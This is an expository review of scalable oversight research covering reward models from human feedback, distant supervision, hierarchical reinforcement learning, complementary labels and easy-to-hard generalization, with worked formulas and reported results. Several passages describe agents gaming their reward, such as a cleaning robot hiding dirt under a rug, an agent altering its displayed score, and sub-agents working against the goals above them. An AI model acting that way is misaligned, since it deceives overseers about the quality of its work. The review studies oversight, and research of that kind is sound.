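# Distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning for tasks that people cannot evaluate directly

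## Tasks whose results people cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully evaluate because judging it costs too much or is too hard. The problem matters because developers train many AI systems on human opinions of their output, and this training is only as good as those opinions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem and suggested several remedies, including distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning. Distant supervision means training a system on aggregate facts, rules or noisy hints about the right answers instead of a judgement of each answer. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a long task among agents arranged in levels, where each level sets goals for the one below. Both techniques are older than the 2016 paper,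 which proposed them for a new purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether either works on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly.

### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, and is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts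 it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

Formally, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

over all the steps up to the horizon, where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent is a language model and the task is to write a ten-thousand-word essay arguing that a country should tax land instead of income. The policy is the model, the state is the assignment plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or a piece of a word. The trajectory is the finished essay, with a horizon of ten thousand steps or more. The reward is missing, because although one line of code can check whether a room is warm, nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an argument about land taxes is any good.

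Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the reward on readers' judgments. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. These choices are used to train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score a human judge would give. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

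The link between comparisons and scores is a simple formula. If the reward model gives essay A the score r(A) and essay B the score r(B), then the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that a reader chooses a given one is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises an option's probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the readers' actual choices as closely as possible.

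A trained reward model can score any number of essays without a reader. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), credits the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 with cutting human interaction about a thousandfold. But the reward model is only a proxy for the readers, and the readers' choices themselves carry little information. The survey repeats an example in which one option is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest. People who compare them pair by pair will prefer the first option 60 per cent of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average. Lambert explains that the usual set-up also treats the whole response as a single action with a single score. The ten-thousand-word essay therefore gets one number, and the algorithm has to work out which of the thousands of choices in the essay deserved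 it, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

Developers increasingly use programs instead of human judges to check answers in mathematics and programming. Lambert calls this method the newest type of training that follows a model's initial training on text. An essay on land taxes has nothing comparable for a program to check, so it needs a judge, and relying on a judge creates problems.

### Two reasons why feedback runs out

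Ji and colleagues trace scalable oversight to two practical difficulties. Distinguishing between these difficulties makes most disputes in this field easier to follow.

People can judge some results well, but each judgement takes too long to give often. A careful economist could spend a working day on the essay, follow up its citations, check its figures and reach a verdict that other economists would accept. Ten thousand such verdicts would take that economist about forty years. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls collecting comparisons a critical bottleneck even for ordinary human feedback. One way to reduce the number of comparisons, which goes back to the original method, is to train several reward predictors and ask people only about the pairs on which the predictors disagree most.

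In other cases no person can judge the work reliably, however long they take. The essay might rest on a chain of inference too long for any reader to hold in mind, or on a kind of evidence that economists as a group tend to misread. Ji and colleagues give book summaries, complex code and weather forecasts as examples of hard-to-evaluate work, though forecasts seem an odd choice because they can eventually be checked against the weather. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision breaks down when an agent works faster than a person can review, and also when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Both problems can occur in the same system.

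A method that solves the first problem may not solve the second. If readers of the essay make random mistakes, some too generous and some too harsh, averaging over n independent readers shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting judgements more efficiently, or getting more use out of each one, then brings the system closer to the truth. But if all readers overrate confident prose by the same amount, averaging over more readers does not reduce that error, and a more efficient method only teaches the model faster that confident prose earns higher ratings.

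The term "scalable oversight" has been used both for tasks that are expensive to evaluate and for tasks that people cannot judge, which causes some confusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions. The 2016 definition, from Amodei and colleagues, concerns the effective use of limited human oversight, while the 2022 definition, from Bowman and colleagues, concerns systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question about systems more capable than their overseers, whereas *READY or Not* (2026) traces to the same literature the idea of supervision as a costly resource with a budget. The reading in *READY or Not* fits the 2016 text better. Amodei and colleagues wrote of an objective "too expensive to evaluate frequently",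 and they assumed that the designer either knows the right objective or can evaluate it somehow, such as by asking a person. Their proposals therefore mainly address cost, and it would take a separate argument to show that they carry over to work that nobody can judge.

### The office-cleaning robot and the proposals of 2016

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Since nobody can spend hours on every training example, the designers have to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals usually, but not always, agree with the real aim. A robot rewarded when no dirt is visible can earn the same reward by covering the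 dirt up. The robot should also throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones, and a check for visible dirt wouldn't detect that it had thrown away a phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would, but the robot can't ask about every object.

The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or attempts, while its designers still evaluate it on all of them. The aim is for the agent to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if it saw the reward for every attempt. In one variant, the attempts that come with a reward are chosen at random. The authors were most interested in a variant where the agent requests the reward when it would learn most from it. The simplest approach is to discard every attempt without a reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but the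 authors expected this to be very slow.

To do this, the agent has to find signals that predict the reward but are easier to obtain, and learn when each one is reliable. The cleaning robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is a rougher but still useful substitute for the answer. It could also use the attempts without a reward to learn how its surroundings behave, since that knowledge doesn't depend on any score. The simplest proposed technique is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. This model closely resembles the reward model used in training from human feedback today, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later based a research direction on learning the reward function from the user's feedback.

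The paper proposed experiments for this idea but did not report any. In an easy one, an agent would learn to balance a pole on a moving cart while seeing the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts. In a harder one, an agent would learn Atari video games from a few direct reports of the reward plus the score on the screen, perhaps in a version where it could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

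Amodei and colleagues also hoped that a reliable but rare reward would encourage transparency. If a robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the reward the robot is trying to get, so the robot loses a useful signal and gains nothing. The argument seems sound as long as the inspection behind the rare reward is reliable. If the inspector never looks under the rug either, the robot also gets the rare reward when it hides the mess.

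In distant supervision, as the paper describes it, people provide information about a system's decisions "in the aggregate" or "noisy hints about the correct evaluations", rather than evaluating even a small fraction of the decisions. The paper's examples come from systems that process text. With generalized expectation criteria, a user supplies a statistic about the whole population of cases, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average. With DeepDive, a system for extracting data from documents, users write rules that each produce many weak labels. Another method starts with labelling rules that catch only a few of the relevant cases and extrapolates more general patterns from them. For the land-tax essay, people could supply a statistic about how often sound essays on the subject concede a point to the other side, or write a rule that marks down any quotation that does not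 occur in the work it cites, without anyone having to grade the essay.

Standard methods of this kind assume that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. An agent violates that assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. The paper presented the extension to agents as future work and as a complement to semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives hierarchical reinforcement learning a little more space than distant supervision and endorses it more warmly, as "a particularly promising approach to oversight". A top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions that each extend over a long time or a large area, and it receives rewards on a similarly long timescale. It delegates each action to a sub-agent, which receives a synthetic reward for completing the action correctly, meaning a reward that comes from the agent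 above and not from the outside task. Sub-agents can delegate further, down to the level where an agent moves a motor or writes a word. In the essay, the top level might choose the thesis and the order of the arguments, a middle level might take on the section about rents, and the lowest would write its sentences.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the top-level agent makes few decisions and doesn't have to learn how to implement them, so very sparse rewards may be enough for it. The agents below make many decisions, but they get frequent synthetic rewards that require no human time. The approach depends on those synthetic rewards being good, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that sub-agents may act against the real goals of the agent above them.

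In this scheme people judge only the final result, and the system judges the parts. Later proposals have people judge the parts instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes two of these proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as ways of breaking a hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that people can supervise and then recombine. The earlier scheme also divides a task, but we can't infer much about whether people can judge the parts from evidence that agents learn faster in a hierarchy.

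### Outcome supervision and process supervision

A second pair of terms describes which parts of a trajectory receive feedback. Outcome supervision is feedback on only the final result or the trajectory as a whole, while process supervision is feedback on each step. An examiner who writes a single mark at the end of the land-tax essay gives outcome supervision, and one who marks every inference in the margin gives process supervision.

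*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the difference in terms of reinforcement learning. Under process supervision, the learner receives a separate reward for each state and action. Under outcome supervision, it receives the same states and actions but only the sum of the rewards. Human feedback is usually outcome supervision in this sense, because people compare whole responses. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) defines outcome supervision more narrowly, as rewarding only the final answer. Unlike a sum over all the steps, a check of the final answer can't take account of a mistake in the middle. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning as the main weakness of such checks.

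How much this matters probably depends on the subject. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) predicts that the two kinds of feedback will agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In an essay, a wrong step can easily leave the conclusion intact, and may even make it more persuasive. Process supervision also requires many judgements where outcome supervision requires one. This helps with hard judgements only if the steps are easier to judge than the whole, and it may make the problem of cost worse.

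### Three positions

On one view, coarse signals can be enough. A total score, a rule or a hint carries some information about every decision behind it, and with enough trajectories a learning algorithm may recover the value of each step. If that is right, people don't need to read an essay line by line, and perhaps don't need to grade most essays at all. This requires the coarse signal to keep tracking quality after a system has been trained hard to optimize it.

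Others would divide the task so that people judge the parts. A reader who can't assess a ten-thousand-word essay on land taxes may still be able to tell whether one paragraph follows from the figures it cites. This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and correct verdicts on the parts can be combined into a correct verdict on the essay.

Sceptics hold that nobody has shown either remedy to work where human judgement is "systematically flawed", a phrase from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They can cite *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

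## The case for learning from totals, rules and partial labels

Most of the evidence that coarse signals can be enough comes from work on software that reads text. Researchers used distant supervision to train these programs without paying people to label every example, and their results give some idea of how far many poor labels can replace a few good ones.

### Labels from a database

Relation extraction is the task of finding facts in text, for example that a person was born in a certain city. To train a program to do this, people ordinarily read sentences and mark the relation each one expresses. This is slow, and the standard hand-labelled collection of the 2000s held only about 17,000 examples.

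Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, took their labels from Freebase, a large public database of facts. They assumed that a sentence naming both entities in a known fact probably expresses that fact. Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia, so "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" becomes a training example for the relation "contains" without anyone having to read it. According to *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues, 2015), the earliest version of this method, by Craven and Kumlien in 1999, matched entries in a database of yeast proteins to research articles.

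Mintz and colleagues used 1.8 million facts covering 102 relations and 940,000 people, places and other entities. They trained their program on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and tested it on another 400,000. It extracted 10,000 facts, of which about two in three were correct (a precision of 67.6 per cent). Human annotators helped to check the output, according to *An Overview of Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Hogan, 2022).

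The labels are often wrong. Mintz and colleagues discuss the sentence "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France". Nantes is in France, so the method labels the sentence "contains", although it is about a royal decree on religion. Pawar, Palshikar and Bhattacharyya (2017), in *Relation Extraction*, distinguish between a relation that holds in the world and a sentence stating that it holds. Distant supervision makes this mistake because it treats the database's facts about the world as facts about what the sentence says.

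The program can still learn because useful patterns recur more often than most useless ones. "The capital of" links many pairs of places that stand in the relation, while few other sentences resemble the one about the edict. The program also combines evidence from different sentences about the same pair. A sentence that calls "Saving Private Ryan" "Steven Spielberg's film" might mean that he wrote or produced it, and a program might interpret a sentence saying that he directed "Saving Private Ryan" to mean that he ran a company of that name. Together, the two sentences suggest that it is a film and he is its director.

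Pooling does little to correct errors that follow a pattern. Sterckx and colleagues cite a sentence about Barack Obama ending American military involvement in Iraq, which the method labels as stating that he was born in the United States. Most heads of government were born in the country they govern, so a program could easily learn that governing a country is a sign of being born there, and training it on more newspapers would only strengthen the association. Freebase had no nationality for 78.5 per cent of the people in it, so the method may also label a sentence that states someone's nationality as one that doesn't.

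The error rate depends on the text and the database. Hogan cites a 2021 manual check in which as many as 53 per cent of the automatic labels were incorrect. The researchers who did the check concluded that automatic labels are also a poor basis for testing a program, and called for tests on manual labels. Even where distant supervision removes people from training, someone still has to judge a sample carefully to find out whether it worked, a point about oversight that I think is too easily forgotten.

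### "At least one sentence"

A weaker assumption avoids many of these errors. In 2010 Riedel, Yao and McCallum, working with *New York Times* articles, assumed that at least one sentence naming the pair expresses the known fact, rather than every such sentence. In this approach, called multi-instance learning, the label applies to the group of sentences, and the learner has to work out which of them express the fact.

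In a simple version, the program gives each sentence a probability p of expressing the relation. If the sentences are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For three sentences with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, P is about 0.84. Training raises P for groups whose fact is in the database. If each p comes from a standard logistic score, the upward push on a sentence's score is proportional to its current p, so the sentence at 0.8 gets eight times the push of a sentence at 0.1. Training therefore mostly raises the score of the sentence that already looks most convincing and has little effect on the edicts. It also reinforces a bad first guess, and Sterckx and colleagues describe models of this kind as cumbersome to train and sensitive to their starting values.

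A label for a group resembles the feedback that people can give on long pieces of work. A reader who reports that an essay on land taxes contains at least one false claim, without finding it, has labelled a group of sentences. Multi-instance learning can use such reports when there are many essays and the false claims have something in common.

People can also judge patterns instead of individual items. Sterckx and colleagues started from automatic labels and asked a person to mark which short grammatical links between two names, such as "and his wife", indicate the relation. Each judgement sets the label of every sentence that contains the link. The marking took about five minutes per relation, and the resulting program reached an F1 score of 36 per cent in a standard test from 2014, matching the best systems of the time. (F1 combines precision with the share of true facts that a program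 finds.) An earlier attempt to clean up automatic labels used 23,425 annotations of individual examples and raised F1 by 4 per cent.

### A figure for the whole population

Generalized expectation criteria can work without a label on any item or group. The population figure might be that 30 per cent of student essays on land taxes contain an arithmetical mistake. The model reads a large pile of unmarked essays and gives each one a probability of containing a mistake. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximize

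L(θ) − λ · D(s, m(θ)),

where L(θ) measures how well the model fits whatever labelled examples there are, s is the stated figure, m(θ) is the model's average prediction over the unmarked essays, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D measures the gap between the two figures. A common choice for a yes-or-no label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = s ln(s/m) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − m)).

When s is 30 per cent, the penalty is about 0.082 for a model whose predictions average 50 per cent, about 0.006 if they average 35 per cent, and zero if they average 30 per cent.

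An average is a loose constraint. If 30 per cent of essays contain a mistake, a model can match that figure without learning which ones do, either by giving every essay a 30 per cent chance of a mistake or by confidently picking the wrong 30 per cent. Users get more out of the method by stating figures for narrower groups, such as the share of mistakes among essays that calculate a tax yield. Each extra figure rules out some of the models that matched the others by accident, but somebody has to know the figure and it has to be correct.

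Work on relation extraction offers some evidence that knowing the overall share of each label can help. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Looking Beyond Label Noise* that automatic labelling distorts the share of each relation as well as mislabelling individual sentences. In one dataset, 74 per cent of the automatically labelled training sentences were marked "no relation", compared with 86 per cent of the test sentences, which people had labelled. A neural network trained on the automatic labels chose "no relation" for 76 per cent of the test sentences, much closer to the training share than to the correct one.

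To isolate the effect, Ye and colleagues built five training sets of about 10,000 sentences from human-labelled data and distorted the shares a little more in each. Accuracy on the test fell steadily, although every label was as good as before. Their correction multiplies the model's probability for each relation by

(share in the test population) / (share in the training data)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "no relation" a probability of 0.45 and some relation 0.55. With the shares above, and all relations treated as one class, the corrected probability of "no relation" is about 0.63, and the answer changes. The correction raised F1 by up to 23 per cent of its previous value. It assumes that sentences expressing a given relation look the same in both populations, and it needs a small sample with human labels to estimate the true shares.

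### Rules that disagree

In the data-extraction system DeepDive, one labelling rule might mark two people as married if "and his wife" stands between their names, and another might mark them as unmarried if a database lists them as siblings. In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph with DeepDive*, Palomares, Ahres and colleagues (2016) used the system to extract more than 140,000 distinct relations from Wikipedia, covering company founders and family relations, with an average precision above 90 per cent. This precision is much higher than the 67.6 per cent of 2009, but the set of relations is far narrower.

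Rules conflict, and data programming is a way to combine them. It treats each rule as a noisy witness with its own accuracy. Take three rules that are right 90, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and return yes, no and no for the same sentence. A majority vote gives no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, though, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.57,

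which is a probability of 0.72. The one good rule outweighs two weak ones.

This calculation needs the accuracies, and it might seem that only someone with the right answers could supply them. But independent rules reveal their accuracies through how often they agree. With the figures above, the 90 per cent rule and the 70 per cent rule agree on 66 per cent of sentences, the 90 and the 60 on 58 per cent, and the 70 and the 60 on 54 per cent. For any pair of rules i and j with accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, define

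mᵢⱼ = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

The three values are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, which gives a₁ = 0.9. This is the correct accuracy of the best rule, found without anyone looking at the right answers. The formula also assumes that each rule does better than chance and errs equally often on true and false cases. For tasks that people cannot evaluate, this is probably the most attractive result in the literature on weak labels.

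It depends heavily on the rules being independent. Suppose the two weaker rules are copies of each other, perhaps because two people took them from the same textbook. The second no then adds no information. If their shared accuracy is 0.7, the true probability of yes is 0.79, but treating them as independent gives 0.62. If their shared accuracy is 0.6, the true probability is 0.86.

The copies distort the estimated accuracies even more. Two copies agree on every sentence, so their m is 1. If the copies are 70 per cent accurate, the same formula estimates the accuracy of the 90 per cent rule at 66 per cent and that of the copies at 100 per cent. The procedure then treats the weak rules as always correct and returns "no". Users can correct for this if they know which rules depend on each other, but they can't tell from agreement alone whether two rules are both accurate or share a source. The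 same problem arises with human judges who share a mistake.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply weak labels directly to scalable oversight. They observe that experts become narrower as problems become harder. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. This verdict is a complementary label, which identifies one wrong answer without identifying the right one.

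Their method is for multiple-choice questions with K options, each of which belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organizers ask one randomly chosen specialist only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one.

Let A be the accuracy of the AI system and q the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. A correct answer always avoids that option. An incorrect answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one that the specialist ruled out, so it hits the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1). The expected value of q is therefore (A + K − 2)/(K − 1), and solving for A gives the estimator

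estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

A system that chooses among four options with an accuracy of 0.7 avoids the ruled-out option 90 per cent of the time, from which we can recover its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Complementary labels give a less precise estimate than the same number of ordinary labels. With n complementary labels the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, against A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many. In the example this is about 3.9 times as many. With 300 labels of either kind, the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points for complementary labels and 2.6 for ordinary ones. The ratio rises quickly as the number of options grows and accuracy falls. With 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2, it takes 71 complementary labels to replace one ordinary label.

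Since random questioning produces both kinds of label, Yin and colleagues also combine them. One version averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. Another finds the accuracy that makes the full set of labels most probable. The two versions give nearly the same results.

The experiments used small OpenAI models on four sets of exam questions, with 300 ordinary labels per run, or 120 for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. No specialists took part, and the researchers generated the complementary labels from the answer keys by picking wrong options at random. Each estimate below is a percentage averaged over three runs, followed by the average standard deviation within a run.

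| Test | Accuracy on all questions | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 77.97 | 78.33 ± 2.38 | 77.00 ± 7.95 | 77.97 ± 1.79 |
| MedQA (4 options) | 92.66 | 92.89 ± 1.48 | 92.67 ± 2.67 | 91.86 ± 1.13 |
| GPQA (4 options) | 59.52 | 64.17 ± 4.39 | 59.17 ± 9.42 | 65.14 ± 3.30 |
| MATH (5 options) | 44.21 | 47.56 ± 2.88 | 48.44 ± 7.72 | 44.87 ± 2.37 |
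| MATH with written reasoning | 83.89 | 84.89 ± 2.07 | 80.44 ± 4.98 | 83.86 ± 1.56 |

The combination used K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one. Its estimates differed from the accuracy on all questions by 1.42 points on average, compared with 1.92 for ordinary labels alone. When Yin and colleagues used enough complementary labels to match the variance of the ordinary ones, the average error was 2.83 points, and four of the five estimates were too low by two or three points. This may be chance, since there were only three runs per test, but it is a slight concern because the estimator should have no bias.

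They then tested two tasks closer to the motivating case, again with labels derived from the known answers. On medical abstracts sorted by disease, complementary labels alone gave an accuracy of 68.8 per cent, against 70.4 for ordinary labels. On 496 Japanese financial reports, which the system had to sort into 16 industries, complementary labels gave an accuracy of 10.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, a result too poor to be useful. With 3,269 reports, the standard deviation fell to 5.9 points.

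#### Training on ruled-out answers

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels as a training signal. They used two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, which try different workflows for a language model, such as drafting several answers and then choosing among them, and keep those that score well. The model's parameters don't change. The score is normally accuracy on questions with known answers, but here it was either q or the accuracy estimated from q. On GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts, the workflows found by the search beat seven designed by hand.

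This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't include the same search guided by correct answers, so we can't tell how much the weaker labels hurt performance. The researchers also reported whichever of the two scores did better, and the choice sometimes mattered. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2 per cent with q and 42.4 with the estimated accuracy, while on the medical abstracts it reached 61.6 with q and 67.8 with the estimate. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger variance of the estimate. I expect a different cause, because multiplying q by K − 1 scales real differences and noise equally and leaves the ranking of workflows unchanged.

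The search programs may react to the absolute size of a score, or separate runs may have differed by luck. Luck could have had a large effect. GPQA had 88 questions for choosing among workflows, and with one ruled-out option per question, the estimated accuracy of a workflow with a true accuracy of 47 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 12 points.

#### If the ruled-out option isn't random

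The estimator has no bias only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Picking the specialist at random guarantees this as long as specialists answer correctly. Yin and colleagues warn that asking people for the most plausible wrong option would break the assumption, and it is easy to work out by how much. Let c be the probability that, when the system is wrong, the ruled-out option is the one it chose. The estimator then converges to

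1 − (K − 1)(1 − A)c,

which equals A only when c is 1/(K − 1).

Suppose again that there are four options and the true accuracy is 0.7. If people rule out obviously wrong options, which the system seldom chooses, c might be 0.1 instead of one third, and the estimate would be 0.91. If they rule out the most tempting wrong option, c might be 0.6, and the estimate would be 0.46. Collecting more labels would reduce the random error in either estimate but not the bias.

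Specialists' mistakes also greatly lower the estimate. If 5 per cent of the ruled-out options are correct, q drops from 0.90 to 0.87 and the estimate from 0.70 to 0.61. With 16 options and a true accuracy of 0.20, the same error rate lowers the estimate to 0.09. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for biased and noisy complementary labels but did not test them in their paper, and their experiments could not show how often real specialists are wrong.

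A more basic limit is that the method suits only questions that are too broad for one person but that a committee of specialists could answer. If every specialist can reliably say whether an answer lies in their field, then asking all K of them identifies the right answer. The method saves the expense of convening the committee each time, but it doesn't help when the responsible specialist is also wrong. It also needs a list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can take this form, as when engineers looking for a bug each confirm that it isn't in their component, but it is harder to see what the options would be for an essay on land taxes.

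### When the agent changes its own data

Every method so far starts with a fixed collection of examples. Wikipedia doesn't change because a program has learned to read it, and a patient's disease is the same whichever option the system picks. But an agent's actions change its data, as Amodei and colleagues warned, and this causes two distinct problems.

One is that steps in the same attempt resemble each other, so their labels carry less information than their number suggests. If n labels come from attempts of m steps each, and the errors within an attempt have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

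n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels. A thousand labels from ten attempts of a hundred steps, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 20. More attempts would solve this, at a cost.

The other problem is that the population changes as the agent learns. Suppose 30 per cent of student essays contain an arithmetical mistake, and a developer uses that figure to train a model that detects mistakes in an AI system's essays. As the system improves, the true share might drop to 5 per cent, but the penalty would keep pulling the detector's average prediction towards 30 per cent. Labelling rules have the same weakness. A rule that treats a long bibliography as a sign of careful work may be reliable for student essays but unreliable for essays by a system whose reward depends on that rule, because training favours whatever the rule overrates.

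The longer a task is, the more likely a new policy is to enter a situation that the old labels don't cover. If the chance is 1 per cent at each step, it rises to 63 per cent over a hundred steps. Yin and colleagues' training experiment avoids this problem because its workflows answer separate questions from a fixed list. An agent that diagnoses a patient by ordering one test after another would choose its own questions, so specialists' verdicts on an earlier version's cases might not apply to the new ones.

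Developers could collect fresh data after every round of training and re-estimate the rules' accuracies and the population figures. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this can work, since their correction recovered much of the performance lost when the shares shifted. But they had to estimate the new shares only once, and they did so from hand-labelled sentences. An agent in training would need such a sample repeatedly, labelled by people who can judge its latest work.

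## The case for signals from easier tasks and rare expert judgements

People who cannot judge an agent's latest work may still be able to judge easier work of the same kind. An economist with no time for ten-thousand-word essays on land taxes can mark one-page answers about supply and demand. A model trained on those marks may also get better at the long essays, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. If it does, nobody has to mark the long ones. Researchers can also save the economist's time by asking for verdicts on only a few of the long essays and using them to correct a judge who is less expert but easier to consult.

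### Easy questions as training for hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions came from four public collections covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps. Easy word problems took two or three steps, and hard ones six to eleven. The main model, Llama-2-70b, needed very little training. Some versions used only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

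The measure of success was

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

The share of the gap recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy questions, divided by the gain from training on hard questions. Both gains are measured against the model's accuracy with no examples. If a model gets 50 per cent of hard questions right with no examples, 60 per cent after hard training and 58 per cent after easy training, easy training has recovered 80 per cent of the gap. In the actual results, the share recovered was usually between 70 and 100 per cent.

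Ten solved examples are unlikely to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge from its initial training on text, and that the examples only brought it out. This would explain why the difficulty of the examples mattered so little, but it would also mean that easy examples don't help with an ability the model lacks. The researchers also could not rule out that the training text contained some of the test questions and their answers.

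Easy labels can also be a better use of money. When hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending a fixed budget on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Training on easy questions also did better than training on hard ones when 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates like these are realistic, since people with doctorates or studying for them get up to 40 per cent of some specialised physics problems wrong.

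The benefit shrinks as the training questions get easier. On college science questions, Hase and colleagues recovered 74 per cent of the gap with eighth-grade questions and 57 per cent with third-grade ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results from six benchmarks with ten levels of difficulty. Generalization was limited and fell significantly as the training and test levels moved apart, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

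These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies define difficulty differently. The 2025 levels come from a statistical model of how language models perform on each question, while most of the 2024 measures describe what people find hard. Hase and colleagues found that the hardest questions often differed from one of their measures to another. The human measures probably matter more for oversight, because what people find hard affects which work they can label.

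Easy and hard tasks may also need to look alike for training on one to help with the other. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler cases of a procedure helped with more complex ones under every training method except imitating examples. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. A developer who trains a model on one-page answers because people can mark them would therefore need to know that a long essay is a harder version of the same task rather than a different task on the same subject.

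### A reward model trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the model that evaluates answers instead of the one that produces them. They assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that a reward model trained on easy problems will therefore stay accurate on hard ones. They mainly used 12,500 competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The models could train on solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only on the questions for levels 4 and 5.

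The reward model scores each step of a solution, and these scores can be used to weight a vote among many solutions written by the problem-solving model. Each solution counts as a vote for its answer, with a weight that depends on its score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters correctly answered 52.5 per cent of a 500-problem test. An unweighted vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.4 per cent, even after training on all five levels. The weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, as the assumption predicts. Taking the highest-scoring solution worked less well, perhaps because a single mistake by the reward model can then decide the answer.

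A reward model trained on introductory programming problems also helped with harder ones. The larger of two models completely solved 6.0 per cent of interview-level problems with a single attempt and no reward model, and 10.7 per cent when the reward model chose among 16 attempts.

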